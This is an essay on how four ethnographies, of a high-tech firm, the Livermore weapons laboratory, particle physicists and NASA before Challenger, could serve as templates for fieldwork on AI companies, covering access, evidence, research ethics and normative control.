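# Ethnographies of Engineering Firms and Weapons Laboratories as Templates for Studying AI Labs

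## What workplace ethnography is, and the four studies in brief

Ethnography describes a group's way of life from long, close contact with its members. Anthropologists developed it in villages and small island societies, and workplace ethnography applies the same approach to people at their jobs. Researchers discussing how to study the companies that build advanced AI often use four such studies, published between 1988 and 1996, as models. Gideon Kunda wrote about engineers at an American high-tech corporation, Hugh Gusterson about nuclear weapons designers at the Livermore laboratory in California, Sharon Traweek about particle physicists, and Diane Vaughan about NASA in the years before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

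### How an ethnographer works

The main technique is participant observation, which means taking part in a group's daily activities while recording them. The researcher typically spends a year or two with the group, learning its language or jargon, joining in as far as people allow, asking questions and taking notes. Researchers usually use interviews and recordings too, but Howell (2018), in *Ethnography*, puts observation first because what people say they do is often very different from what they do, and only someone who stays a long time sees both. Social scientists have regarded interviews as an unreliable guide to what people do for more than half a century, according to *Institutional Obstacles to Ethnographic Observation in Engineering Industry*, a paper on research among working engineers.

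The method is also open-ended. A survey researcher writes the questions before meeting anyone, whereas an ethnographer tries to find out what members themselves treat as important. Bronislaw Malinowski, whose work in the Trobriand Islands of the western Pacific set the standard for British anthropology, told fieldworkers to record the drab and ordinary as carefully as the astonishing. In an office, the ordinary material might include who speaks first in a review meeting, which deadlines people joke about, or how an engineer has to phrase a worry before colleagues will take it seriously. Members seldom mention these things to a visitor because they take them for granted.

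Critics within anthropology argued in the 1980s that fieldwork is highly personal, and that the researcher's training and temperament affect the findings. Clifford Geertz, one of the best-known American anthropologists, had already called participant observation a kind of fiction, because both sides know that the visitor is not a real member and will leave. Howell accepts this but replies that the fiction is necessary. This matters for the four studies because each rests largely on one person's notes and judgment, and nobody can rerun the fieldwork. Readers have to check them against other sources, such as documents or the reactions of people who worked in the same place.

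### From distant villages to laboratories and companies

During the first half of the twentieth century, most anthropological fieldwork took place in small communities in Africa, Asia, Oceania and the Americas. Exceptions included William Foote Whyte's 1943 study of young Italian American men in a poor part of Boston, and an earlier study at the Hawthorne telephone works near Chicago, where management researchers put an observer in a room to watch men wire switching equipment. Still, few anthropologists thought of a corporation or a physics laboratory as a place to do fieldwork.

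In a 1972 essay, *Up the Anthropologist*, the Berkeley anthropologist Laura Nader called for "studying up", that is, research on people and institutions that hold power. Part of her argument was scientific. Somebody who looks for the causes of a slum's poverty only inside the slum will miss the banks and insurers that have decided not to do business there. The other part concerned democracy, because citizens depend on agencies and corporations whose workings they cannot see, and anthropologists were good at describing unfamiliar institutions. The phrase implies that earlier fieldworkers had been studying down, and many of them reject that. Howell describes village researchers as struggling to gain acceptance, often at the mercy of their hosts and rarely able to influence anything. That may well be a fair account of fieldwork, but it does not really answer Nader, whose complaint was about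 what the discipline as a whole had left out.

A different push came from the history and philosophy of science. Thomas Kuhn and others had argued that scientists work in communities with shared and distinctive habits of thought, which raised the question of what those habits were in a given field. Understanding Society's *Ethnography of high-energy physics* (2025), an essay on a philosophy of social science blog, presents close fieldwork as one way to answer it. One of its examples is Paul Rabinow's study of young scientists who joined the new biotechnology industry around 1980 when they could have had promising university careers, a choice many AI researchers have since faced. Another is Arpita Roy's long fieldwork at CERN, the European particle physics center, where she began in 2007 to look for beliefs that physicists hold collectively without being aware of them.

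"Corporate culture" had become a fashionable explanation of business success, which gave researchers in management schools a reason to study companies the way an anthropologist studies a village. The 1980s dispute over fieldwork in former colonies also led many anthropologists to look for subjects in their own countries. That dispute can't explain the earliest of the four studies, since Traweek was doing fieldwork from 1976.

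The anthropology of science was not yet a recognized subfield when Gusterson arrived in Livermore in 1987 as a third-year graduate student. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, he recalls that what he calls an indulgent dissertation committee had let him drop a plan to work in Africa. According to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*, he took on the project partly because he wanted to extend anthropology to institutions of power in the West, which is more or less Nader's program, and partly because he had been an antinuclear activist. Ten years later the subject needed less defending. *Locating and Intervening* (Downey and Dumit, 1997) opened a collection of such work by observing that nobody can say no to science, technology and medicine, even someone who would like to.

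### The four studies side by side

| Author | Book | Site | Period of fieldwork | Main evidence | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharon Traweek | *Beamtimes and Lifetimes* (1988) | Stanford Linear Accelerator Center (SLAC); also KEK in Japan and Fermilab in Illinois | Five years from 1976 | Observation, interviews | How do particle physicists see their world, train newcomers and produce knowledge? |
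| Gideon Kunda | *Engineering Culture* (1992) | Engineering division of "Tech", a large American company | Mid-1980s | Observation, interviews, company texts | What does a celebrated corporate culture do to the people who work in it? |
| Hugh Gusterson | *Nuclear Rites* (1996) | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, California | About two years from 1987 | Life among employees, interviews | Why would a graduate spend a career designing weapons that could kill millions? |
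| Diane Vaughan | *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) | NASA | None on site; records of decisions up to January 1986 | Archived documents, interviews | Why did NASA launch Challenger, and did managers break rules to do it? |

The fieldwork dates are approximate. Traweek knew SLAC before her fieldwork, from a part-time job in its public information office between 1972 and 1975. The physicist Anne Kernan, who reviewed the book for Physics Today (1990), could not tell how Traweek had divided the five years among the three laboratories, though SLAC clearly got most of the attention. Kunda's book grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT's Sloan School of Management, *Engineering culture* (1987), so he must have been at the company before that year. Gusterson told the magazine Guernica that he lived at the weapons site for two years, while *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), a review in MIT Technology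 Review, gives two and a half. The difference matters little, because all three researchers stayed long enough to see people on ordinary days.

Vaughan's book stretches the definition of ethnography because she began work only after the event she studied, the breakup of Challenger shortly after liftoff on January 28, 1986, which killed its crew of seven. She calls the result a historical ethnography. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she says it "really became an ethnography" when she decided to go back past the eve of the launch, into years of earlier decisions, and to reconstruct from the records both how people had decided and the culture in which they did so. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, puts the material at 122,000 pages from NASA and 160 interviews by staff of the presidential commission on the accident, to which Vaughan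 added interviews of her own. Her contact with NASA was long and close but mostly on paper, or, as she later wrote in *NASA Revisited*, from a "safe distance". An advantage of this approach is that other researchers can read the same records at the National Archives, whereas they cannot go back to a conversation Kunda overheard in a corridor.

The other three studies also differ in their evidence. Kunda drew on everyday interactions, company rituals, long interviews, and the large body of writing that the company produced about itself. Gusterson had to do much of his work outside the laboratory's working day. He shared three houses with laboratory employees, went to various churches on Sundays, and joined the laboratory's singles' group and its basketball and baseball teams. He later called this approach polymorphous engagement, a mixture of interviews, documents, social life and public events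 for studying organizations that do not allow daily observation inside.

Kunda's question came out of a dispute. His own summary of *Engineering Culture* describes a company whose managers, supported by admiring business writers, credited its culture with driving employees to high performance and personal fulfillment. A smaller group of critics thought the culture was a disguise for tyranny, an attempt to get at employees' minds and hearts. Both camps were making claims about employees' inner lives, which Kunda set out to investigate. Gusterson's question was more personal. He had debated a Livermore scientist at a local high school and found that the man believed passionately that his work was important and honorable. In a later talk, *Who are nuclear weapons scientists*, Gusterson said he wanted to know what it feels like to design such weapons for a living and how the work affects people.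 Traweek asked a broader, less charged question about how a research community keeps itself going from one generation to the next.

### AI labs and what their published rules leave out

An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, reason and carry out long tasks across many subjects. In late 2026 the main ones in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and those in China include Alibaba and Moonshot. They are called labs partly out of habit, since they are businesses with customers and competitors as well as researchers.

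How people in AI labs think matters to outsiders because people there make many decisions about safety, including which dangers to test for, how bad a test result has to be before anyone delays a release, and whose objections count. A lab may publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangers it tests for and what it must do before training or releasing a model. But outsiders can't learn from the framework whether the engineer who ran a required test felt able to report an awkward result just before a launch, or what people at the lab understand by a phrase like "acceptable risk".

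Even a well-equipped reader can misunderstand an organization's documents. The presidential commission on Challenger had the power to question NASA's managers and collect their papers. But in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan says that when she read the transcripts, she realized the commission had not understood the language that one manager and others at the agency were using, and so had not understood how they made decisions. Gusterson thinks an anthropologist can ask why people frame a debate in a particular way, and can write down the worries that scientists confide quietly and would rather not voice in public.

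In *Field Theory*, the sociologist Alondra Nelson (2026) argues that AI systems are opaque partly because they are complex, but also because companies choose to deploy systems that they do not fully understand and rarely open to scrutiny. Commercial incentives make that choice profitable. She adds that social scientists who wait until AI is fully entrenched will only be able to record the consequences. Her argument about incentives seems plausible, but people can respond to the same incentives quite differently, and only evidence from inside a company would show how its employees weigh openness against releasing the next product.

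### Three things a template can supply

Calling an older study a template for research on AI labs can mean several things, and each meaning needs its own justification.

A study can serve as a template for gathering evidence. A researcher who can't get into an AI company could do as Gusterson did and spend time with its employees outside work. Vaughan's method is harder to copy because it requires an archive, and the one she used existed because seven people had died and the government had investigated. Whether a method carries over depends mainly on the practical questions of access, time and ethics. A researcher can use it without believing that AI developers resemble bomb designers in any way.

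A workplace ethnography can also supply a concept, which names a pattern and defines it clearly enough that other people can check for it. Kunda's book is the usual reference for normative control, which means directing people's work by shaping what they believe and feel, and not only by rules or pay. A fieldworker can look for normative control in an AI lab, and the concept is useful even if they find little of it there. But the term has to be used narrowly. Every employer hopes that staff will believe in the work, and if that alone counted as normative control, the term would apply to every company.

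The most ambitious thing a researcher can borrow from these studies is the expectation that because something happened at NASA or Livermore, it is happening, or will happen, at a company training AI models. Newspapers usually assume this when they make such comparisons, and it needs the most support. It requires some reason to think that whatever produced the outcome in the old setting is present in the new one. Scholars disagree about how far such reasoning can go. The historian Peter Galison, whose *Image and Logic* is the main subject of the Understanding Society essay, will not call his chapters on physics laboratories case studies, because he doubts that they yield any precepts about experiment in general. Vaughan is more hopeful, and in *Theorizing disaster* she defends analogical theorizing, her method of comparing unlike organizations to find which parts of an explanation hold in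 both. Nelson's position is somewhere between theirs. She recommends going back to Max Weber and other early theorists of technology because, she writes, their theories teach people to ask the right kinds of questions, though they do not fit the AI era perfectly.

Starting with an expectation also fits poorly with a method that is supposed to be open-ended, since a researcher who is sure of the answer may stop noticing dull, ordinary details. But an expectation need not ruin the study. Based on her earlier research on corporate misconduct and on the commission's report, Vaughan expected to find "amoral, calculating managers" at NASA who had broken the rules under pressure to keep flying. She gave up that prediction when the documents contradicted it.

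## How the researchers got in and what they could see

Vaughan could drop her first explanation of the Challenger launch because the NASA papers contained evidence against it. The other three researchers' chances of a similar surprise depended on who let them in and where those people let them go. Kunda worked inside a company, Traweek moved around open laboratories, Gusterson lived next to a closed one, and Vaughan began her study after the events were over. Anyone studying an AI lab today has roughly the same choices.

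### Inside with permission: Kunda and Traweek

Kunda did fieldwork in Tech's engineering division for about a year, with its managers' consent. He observed people, interviewed them and read the company's own texts, so he could compare a manager's speech about the culture with how the audience talked later. He discusses his method in an appendix subtitled "A Confessional of Sorts". *Reflections on becoming an ethnographer* (Kunda, 2013) returned to the subject two decades later and described institutional pressures that narrow a researcher's choice of method, along with ways around them.

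This arrangement has a weakness because the people who grant access are also among those being studied. Kunda needed managers' consent to study how managers try to shape employees' beliefs. A sponsor can suggest a department that is doing well, or end the visit. Employees may wonder whether the researcher reports to their boss. The pseudonym "Tech" gave employees some protection but made the account harder for outsiders to check.

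Few researchers get that far. *Engineering Culture* came out of a period when companies were proud of their cultures and curious about them, and later teams have had a harder time. *Institutional Obstacles to Ethnographic Observation in Engineering Industry* describes an attempt to follow newly hired engineers through their first jobs. In the first round, eight engineers agreed to take part, but the researchers could not get into any of their workplaces, most often because the employer refused. The team then approached managers first. It offered to sign any non-disclosure agreement a firm wanted, but got only three engineers cleared for fieldwork out of 39 firms. One firm cited trade secrets and the safety training that visitors to its biohazard laboratory needed, and another was in the middle of a takeover. Twice a company said the engineer had declined, but the researchers could not know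 how the company had put the question. The new engineers were almost always willing to talk outside work.

Traweek had an easier start because SLAC did unclassified research and she already knew the lab from working in its public information office. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'Beamtimes' a Look at Little World of Studying Big Ideas*, she studied the physicists at KEK, near Tokyo, less than those in California, so her comparison of the two countries rests on uneven evidence. The difficulty of recognizing what mattered limited her much more than restricted access did. A visitor who is not a physicist can spend a whole night in a control room without realizing which argument is the important one. A long stay helps, though it probably never solves the problem completely.

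Physicists let an anthropologist stay for years, while engineering firms would not allow one in for a few weeks. The team that approached the 39 firms suggests that natural scientists share social scientists' belief that important, unstudied things ought to be studied, whereas the firms saw themselves almost exclusively as businesses. This is a guess, but a reasonable one. The physicists may also have felt safe. Traweek says they thought of themselves as an intellectual elite, perhaps *the* intellectual elite, and they probably did not see an anthropologist's opinion as much of a threat.

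AI labs employ many people trained as scientists, but they are also companies with trade secrets. A researcher there might well agree to take part in a study that the legal department then rejects. Some ethnographers of finance gained access by taking jobs in the industry. Souleles (2018), in *How to Study People Who Do Not Want to be Studied*, mentions Karen Ho, who worked for an investment bank before studying Wall Street, and Caitlin Zaloom, who became a runner at the Chicago Board of Trade through a family friend. The other route is a sponsored residence, in which a lab hosts a researcher without employing them.

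Journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) gives a small-scale example of a residence and how one can end. OpenAI let Hao into its office for three days in 2019. After she published a critical profile, the company refused to talk to her for three years. Three days is long enough for a series of interviews, but people can stay on their best behavior for that long, which nobody can do for a year. A researcher negotiating a longer stay would want written terms beforehand, above all on which meetings are open, who may read drafts, and whether the lab can block publication or only correct errors.

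### Gusterson outside the fence

In a passage that Souleles quotes, Gusterson explains that national security law barred him from watching any of the 8,000 people employed at Livermore do their jobs. He therefore could not have negotiated access to the laboratory's design groups.

Gusterson got his first contact by luck. He told Dreifus (2002, *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*) that an undergraduate in his department at Stanford had a father who designed weapons at Livermore. Gusterson drove down one evening just to ask the father whether the study was feasible. The man asked if he had brought a notebook, then talked for three hours about his life, from an aristocratic family in North Korea to physics in America and a wish to help in the struggle against communism. He introduced Gusterson to colleagues, and Gusterson asked each person he interviewed for more names, in effect getting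 permission from one person at a time.

Gusterson called the rest of his fieldwork "deep hanging out". Besides the shared houses, churches and sports teams, he went to local bars and ate lunch in the laboratory's cafeteria, so he had some access to the laboratory itself. MIT News' *Nuclear weapons scientists' histories probed* reports that he tape-recorded more than 100 interviews with weapons scientists. He told the antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott that he had expected a very hard time as a foreign citizen asking about a top secret facility, and that his acceptance startled him.

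Gusterson could not observe the classified work. He described the weeks before a nuclear test, when designers worked up to eighty hours a week and some slept on cots in their offices, but he had heard about the cots from other people. Relying on referrals also introduces bias, because people refer a researcher to friends and to colleagues they think will make a good impression. Anyone who had quarreled with the group or disliked the idea of the study could easily be left out.

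Still, the chain led him to people he had not expected. He had arrived thinking that the designers would be conservatives worried about communist domination, and his first contact fitted that picture rather well. He might have kept it if he had stopped after ten interviews, but he carried on and met Democrats, former civil rights activists and people who had protested against the Vietnam War.

For AI labs, the counterpart of Livermore's churches and softball fields is the social world of the San Francisco Bay Area, with its shared houses, parties, reading groups and conferences. In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a speech at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, that he was both optimistic about AI and deeply afraid. Clark published the text in his newsletter, but a fieldworker in the room could also have seen who had come from which labs and heard what they said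 to each other about the speech over coffee.

Souleles wanted to study private equity, the business of buying whole companies with mostly borrowed or outside money and selling them at a profit. He called or e-mailed 100 firms in New York, and none agreed. Most never answered, and two showed interest and then went silent. In his second year he started going to industry conferences and following professionals on social media. By the end he had done 103 interviews and attended sixteen conferences and events. He borrows the term "interface ethnography" from Sherry Ortner, who gained access to Hollywood by going to events where a closed community presents itself to the public. He argues that researchers meet a somewhat wider mix of people at such events than through referrals, including newcomers still trying to get ahead.

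A fieldworker at a party in Berkeley will also miss staff who go home to a family every evening or work for Google DeepMind in London. The people who do come may be unusually interested in talking about the dangers of AI, and the fieldworker could easily mistake their opinions for those of the whole staff.

### The case for polymorphous engagement

Gusterson generalized from his experience in a short 1997 essay, *Studying Up Revisited*. He argued that participant observation suits places where a stranger can pitch a tent and wait for people to get used to him, but powerful institutions have guards and lawyers and can refuse entry. If anthropologists treat daily observation as the mark of real research, they will keep studying mostly people who are in no position to refuse. He therefore proposed "to abandon, or at least subordinate" participant observation, the technique that had defined the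 discipline.

Gusterson proposed polymorphous engagement instead. The researcher meets people at several scattered sites, sometimes only online, and gathers material from very different sources. Gusterson's list includes formal interviews like those that journalists and political scientists do, extensive reading of newspapers and official documents, and attention to popular culture. Researchers can use these sources to check one another to some extent. An official history might leave out a dispute that three people mention over dinner, and a dated memo might show that all three have the order of events wrong.

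Rubinstein gave an early response in *Methodological Challenges in the Ethnographic Study of Multilateral Peacekeeping*. He agreed that many questions about powerful people need such methods, but he thought Gusterson's proposal overstated the break with older fieldwork. A researcher who gives up on daily observation still has to get in, win people's trust and understand what they mean.

Rubinstein's study of United Nations military observers in Egypt began with a chance to talk to the mission's chief of staff at a conference. Months later the mission agreed to an informal study but would not let him travel to desert posts in its vehicles. For six weeks he sat in the headquarters bar, the only public room in the building, for four or five hours a day, four days a week. The bar took only prepaid chits, which he was not entitled to buy, so he could not offer anyone a coffee. Some officers suspected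 his motives or thought he would get rich from the film rights. Relations improved through shared interests in computers and guitars, and the travel restriction largely stopped applying in practice. A first refusal may therefore be worth waiting out, though good relations with staff would not have got a researcher into a classified building at Livermore.

The more serious objection is that interviews record what people say they do. The study of engineering firms draws on a classic paper by the sociologists Howard Becker and Blanche Geer, who saw three problems with relying on interviews alone. The interviewer may misunderstand the person's words, and the person may be unable or unwilling to talk about some things and may have a distorted view of other things. Becker had learned what medical students meant by the slang word "crock" by spending his days with them. Familiar words can cause more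 trouble, because nobody thinks to ask what they mean. Nearly every engineer praises teamwork, but some mean people working face to face all day and others mean loosely connected groups in different cities. The meaning of "safety" could easily vary in the same way at an AI lab.

How much secrecy hurts Gusterson's study depends on the question. He observed plenty of life in Livermore, though not the design work, so Yee (1998) goes too far in saying, in a review also titled *Nuclear Rites*, that secrecy left the book based on interviews "rather than participant observation". Conversation and shared meals are good evidence for his questions about what designers believed and how secrecy affected their families. MIT Technology Review mentions a wife who found out what her husband's project was only by sitting in on his interview for the book.

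The same evidence is weak for establishing whether a designer who doubted a calculation spoke up in a review meeting, which is close to what outsiders most want to know about AI labs. A fieldworker at a Berkeley party can learn how an engineer remembers a tense week before a product launch, but the account may reflect how the engineer wants to be remembered. Asking several people separately about the same meeting helps, as do messages written at the time. Hao worked this way for *Empire of AI*. OpenAI did not cooperate with the book, but she interviewed around 260 people, more than 90 of them current or former OpenAI executives and employees, and gathered correspondence and documents. Her method amounted to polymorphous engagement, and it produced far more than her three days in the office could have.

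### Vaughan and the records of an investigation

Vaughan could study NASA without being admitted to its meetings because the government had already collected the documents and questioned the people involved. Unlike the other three researchers, she also did not have the problem of people changing their behavior because a sociologist was in the room.

But an archive has gaps, because people do not write down a shrug or a remark in a parking lot. Those who testified already knew that seven astronauts had died, and they were answering questions from officials who wanted to find a cause. Vaughan discovered that a commission member had misunderstood a NASA manager's language. The transcript preserved the misunderstanding, but someone who had read enough of NASA's other papers could recognize it. Vaughan also interviewed people herself, although by then they had had years to think about the decisions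 they were recalling.

The closest thing to such an archive on an AI lab comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk accused them of abandoning OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Lawyers can demand documents that no company would show an anthropologist, and they can question people under oath.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified in a deposition on October 1, 2025, about a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct. He had sent it to independent board members before the board removed Altman in November 2023. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever acknowledged that he knew some of what he reported only secondhand. The testimony is unusually useful to a researcher because it shows how a complaint reached board members at an AI lab, who supplied the evidence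 and how little anyone checked it. It would be a poor basis for deciding whether the complaints were true.

Exhibits made public in January 2026 included private notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in 2017, when the founders were arguing about the company's structure. OpenAI responded that month with a post accusing Musk's side of quoting the notes selectively. Whether or not that accusation is fair, the presidential commission behind Vaughan's archive was trying to explain an accident, while each side in a lawsuit looks for pages that help it win, and a judge may keep others sealed. A researcher should read whole exhibits where possible, together with the other side's filings, before relying on a striking sentence.

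Vaughan learned most from dull records of engineering decisions in the years before the launch. Musk's case concerns promises to donors and control of the company, so his lawyers have had little reason to ask for minutes of meetings about awkward test results. The exhibits are therefore a better source on founders and directors than on the staff who test models. A lawsuit over harm done by a particular model, or an official investigation of an accident, would probably produce records closer to those Vaughan used.

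### Answering to the people studied

Dreifus asked Gusterson how his methods differed from spying. He replied that he had always identified himself and explained what he was doing, and that people have a right to refuse to be studied. When he gave a talk on his research, one hydrogen bomb designer came in a loincloth, carrying a goat's head with a rattle inside, and shook it every time Gusterson made a point. Gusterson took this as satire, with the designer playing the primitive for the visiting anthropologist. Rubinstein met milder teasing on his first evening with the UN observers, who joked that he had come to see whether they were still Neanderthals.

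Gusterson also argued with the people he studied. When a warhead designer told him that the United States had no treaty commitment to end the arms race, he was so angry that he photocopied the Non-Proliferation Treaty and mailed it to the man. The scientists influenced him too. He had come to Livermore with bad dreams about nuclear war, but they stopped as he absorbed the scientists' ease with the bomb. He believes that an anthropologist who has not changed has not done the fieldwork properly. That may be right, but it might also make readers want an account from someone other than the anthropologist.

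*Nuclear Rites* lets readers see what some of its subjects thought of Gusterson's portrait of them. Yee describes fourteen pages at the end in which nine subjects, including laboratory workers, local church leaders and antinuclear activists, comment on the book. Gusterson could include their responses without giving anyone a veto over the text. The comments are a limited check on his evidence. Nine people are few compared with more than 100 taped interviews. The church leaders and activists could say whether he had described them fairly, but they knew no more than he did about what went on in classified buildings, and the laboratory workers who did know could not have published the details.

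The reviewer in MIT Technology Review admired Gusterson's sympathy for the weapons designers but wanted a different kind of accountability. He thought the book confused respecting people's stories with giving up moral judgment, on an issue in which the public had a stake. Comments from the people studied cannot settle that complaint, and a fieldworker who comes to like the staff of an AI lab should expect the same one.

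Vaughan heard from NASA much later, at an agency luncheon in Washington after a second shuttle, Columbia, was lost in 2003 and the official report was published. She told Columbia Magazine that she was scared because not everyone there loved her book. People came up to thank her or have copies signed, and one woman burst into tears and said she couldn't believe "we did this again". But people who hated the book had no reason to approach her, so these reactions don't show how everyone there felt about it.

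Researchers who study AI labs will find it harder to protect the people they write about, because there are so few leading labs that almost any reader could identify one despite a pseudonym like "Tech". A job title may be enough to identify a person. Showing people the passages about them before publication, and printing their replies if they still object, seems a sensible minimum. Court exhibits are harder to handle, because Gusterson's rule about consent gives little guidance on using documents like Brockman's 2017 notes. Brockman did not write them for a researcher and had no chance to decline the study.

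## Kunda's technology company and control through shared values

Tech's managers described their company as informal and flexible, where engineers did not need close supervision because the company rewarded commitment and initiative. Kunda found that this freedom came with normative control, in which managers also worked hard to shape what engineers believed and felt about the company.

### Etzioni's three kinds of power

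The idea goes back to the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who in 1961 sorted organizations by how they get people to comply. Coercive power relies on force or the threat of it, as in a prison. Utilitarian power relies on wages and other material rewards. Normative power relies on symbols, such as the esteem that a church or political movement can give its members or withhold from them. Etzioni paired each kind with a typical attitude. Prisoners feel alienated, wage earners calculate what the job is worth to them, and believers feel a moral commitment. Some organizations combine more than one kind of power, but a kind that doesn't fit members' attitudes can do damage. A school, for instance, depends largely on the moral commitment of its teachers and students, and may lose it by relying heavily on threats or bonuses.

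Kunda looked for the third kind of power in a business. He defines normative control as the attempt to direct people's efforts by "controlling the underlying experiences, thoughts and feelings that guide their actions" (quoted in Grugulis, Dundon and Wilkinson, 2000, *Cultural control and the "culture manager"*). Employees then act in the company's interest because they identify with its goals and enjoy the work, not because they are forced to or purely for the money.

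In that definition, "attempt" means that a company can practice normative control and fail at it, and "purely" allows for the fact that Tech also paid its engineers and could dismiss them. An engineer who stays until ten at night may believe in the product, want a promotion or fear losing the job, and an observer can't tell which from the late hours alone.

Managers had a practical reason to try control through shared values, because engineering work is hard to measure day by day and close supervision achieves little. In a small firm the owner can make up for this by knowing everyone, and people work hard out of personal loyalty. Richard Edwards, in his well-known 1979 history of control at work, thought such loyalty would decay as a firm grew and that rules or machinery would have to replace it. Tech had grown from a couple of hundred people to tens of thousands, according to Talking About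 Organizations' *Engineered Culture and Normative Control*, a podcast episode on Kunda's book. Its managers tried to keep the loyalty and teach it to people who would never meet the founder.

### How Tech made its culture personal

Managers at Tech began by writing the culture down, so "the culture" became a topic with its own documents, which anyone could quote. Readers usually identify Tech as Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer maker in Massachusetts. That fits with the connections of Edgar Schein, a social psychologist who co-supervised the thesis behind *Engineering Culture* and consulted for DEC from 1966 to 1992. Schein describes the same step in his history of the company, *DEC Is Dead, Long Live DEC*. He says that the values of the founder, Ken Olsen, were in writing, and that the company used them explicitly to train new employees and restated them in documents of all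 sorts.

People then had to act out what the text described. Talking About Organizations mentions internal publications, carefully staged messages from leaders, and trained experts on the culture. One manager told Kunda that you could not make engineers do anything because they had to want to do it, and that the trick was to give them the religion without their knowing how they got it. Few managers were this blunt. Most would probably have said they were explaining how the company worked, and they were doing that too.

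Besides good conduct, Tech expected its members to care about the company, enjoy the work and treat its problems as personal ones. Kunda treats this as a role, in the sociologist Erving Goffman's sense, and looked at how people played it. The same engineer might embrace the role and distance himself from it within an hour. People embraced it when they talked with real excitement about a project or defended the company to outsiders. They practiced role distancing when they used irony or reserve to show that they were not fully the person the company asked them to be.

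Managers tolerated much irony. A company that prides itself on openness can hardly punish an engineer for mocking a slogan, and it can even cite the mockery as evidence of its openness. In a comment included in the publisher's description of *Engineering Culture*, the sociologist W. Richard Scott notes that the pressures affected employees even though they often knew they were being manipulated. Barbara Czarniawska, also quoted there, observed that the cleverest manipulators could turn out to be dupes. Managers who gave talks on commitment had to live up to them too.

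Some people at Tech suffered badly. When engineers have wide freedom over how they work and their projects compete fiercely, they stay late without being ordered to and have nobody to blame for it. Burnout was a familiar subject at Tech, and people could see it as a personal failing or as proof of dedication. Talking About Organizations says Tech got the most out of its people "while breaking their lives in the process". That is strong language for what one fieldworker saw in one division, and Kunda's evidence cannot show how many people it describes. It does show how a company could exhaust people while sincerely telling them they were free.

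### What happens at a presentation ritual

Kunda gives a chapter to what he calls presentational rituals, gatherings where someone speaks for the company's culture to an audience expected to respond as members of it. They include top managers' speeches, training workshops and some ordinary team meetings. One of his cases is a workshop for newly hired engineers that included a session on the culture. Besides lecturing, the instructor had the newcomers describe Tech and connected their descriptions to the official values, so the audience supplied part of the message. If someone made a sour remark, the instructor or another participant could answer it in the language of the culture, for example by welcoming the frankness. The skeptic then had to drop the point or hold up the meeting.

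A British software firm that Grugulis and colleagues studied in 1998 went further. "ConsultancyCo", also a pseudonym, had about 150 employees and a full-time culture manager, who had at least 2 percent of turnover to spend, and £250,000 that year. Twice a year the company took its Manchester staff to a hotel, where the founder briefed them on his plans for the company. The culture manager then ran sessions on teamwork and other "soft" skills, in which staff might dress as sheep, build models or work together to "save the world". Staff also wore costumes at the firm's many parties and outings, dressing as cavaliers or in 1970s fashions.

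The order of events was clever. People had a good reason to attend, because the founder told them things about the company's future that affected their jobs, and they then stayed for the games. Costumes make a director and a recent graduate look equally ridiculous, which may well make them friendlier at work, but they also make anyone who refuses to wear one easy to spot. ConsultancyCo's socials were nominally voluntary and took place in employees' own time, but managers expected people to want to come and to enjoy themselves. The culture manager explained the purpose: "We don't want people coming to work, doing their job and going home."

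The firm's written culture statement helps keep the concept of normative control narrow. Most of its nine lines, such as "Always put the client first" and "Share knowledge with others", are instructions about conduct that any employer might give. The first line, "Have fun and enjoy work", is the clearest case of normative control on the list because it is an instruction about how to feel. An employee can follow the others without feeling anything in particular.

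Grugulis and colleagues also ran a survey, in which 89 percent of respondents said they were fully committed to the company. That commitment can't all be credited to the culture program, because the work was also interesting and well paid, the firm was growing fast, and most employees had been there only a year or two. The researchers concluded that recruitment, pay and the design of the work mattered at least as much. Kunda's study has the same difficulty, since Tech was also successful when he was there.

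### The people the culture did not address

Two telephone operators stayed behind to run the Manchester office while everyone else who worked there was at the hotel. They are a small detail in the study, but every organization of this kind seems to have somebody who keeps working while the others attend. Employees who did attend could still have a lesser part. At ConsultancyCo's sporting competitions, the men competed and the women supported them dressed as cheerleaders.

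Tech's culture was aimed mainly at engineers and managers. Hourly secretaries and other clerical staff worked in the same buildings, as did temporary and contract workers, but the talk of creativity and taking ownership was not really meant for them. The economist Michael Piore, in another comment printed with *Engineering Culture*, counts these workers' exclusion from autonomy among the harms of the new workplace, along with the exhaustion of those who took on too much. In Etzioni's terms, Tech used normative power on engineers and utilitarian power on clerical staff.

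An ethnographer should interview workers whom the company has not asked to believe anything, such as typists. They can often describe the believers well, and they notice how the believers' freedom burdens others. At an AI lab, they would include receptionists, security guards, and contractors who never enter the building. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* describes workers in Kenya who read and labeled disturbing text for OpenAI through an outsourcing firm. A study that interviewed only salaried researchers about the mission could easily miss that talk of the mission doesn't extend to workers outside the payroll.

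### Does cynicism weaken the control?

Writers on corporate culture in the early 1990s tended to assume that it worked. In 1993 the management scholar Hugh Willmott compared it to the thought control in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Critics replied that he had left out the rebellion, which is a large part of Orwell's novel, and that real employees can see through a culture program. Kunda's engineers clearly saw through much of theirs, but it is harder to tell whether that made any difference.

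*Working at a Cynical Distance* (Fleming and Spicer, 2003) describes three views of employee cynicism. Popular management writing treats cynicism as a defect in the employee that needs correcting. A more sympathetic view holds that cynicism is a defense that keeps the company from taking over the self employees had before they joined. According to the third view, which Fleming and Spicer thought was becoming dominant, cynicism may help the company control its employees. Cynical employees feel free because they do not believe the company's slogans, and so they keep acting as if they did. For example, an engineer might joke about the company's mission at lunch and then work all weekend to meet a deadline.

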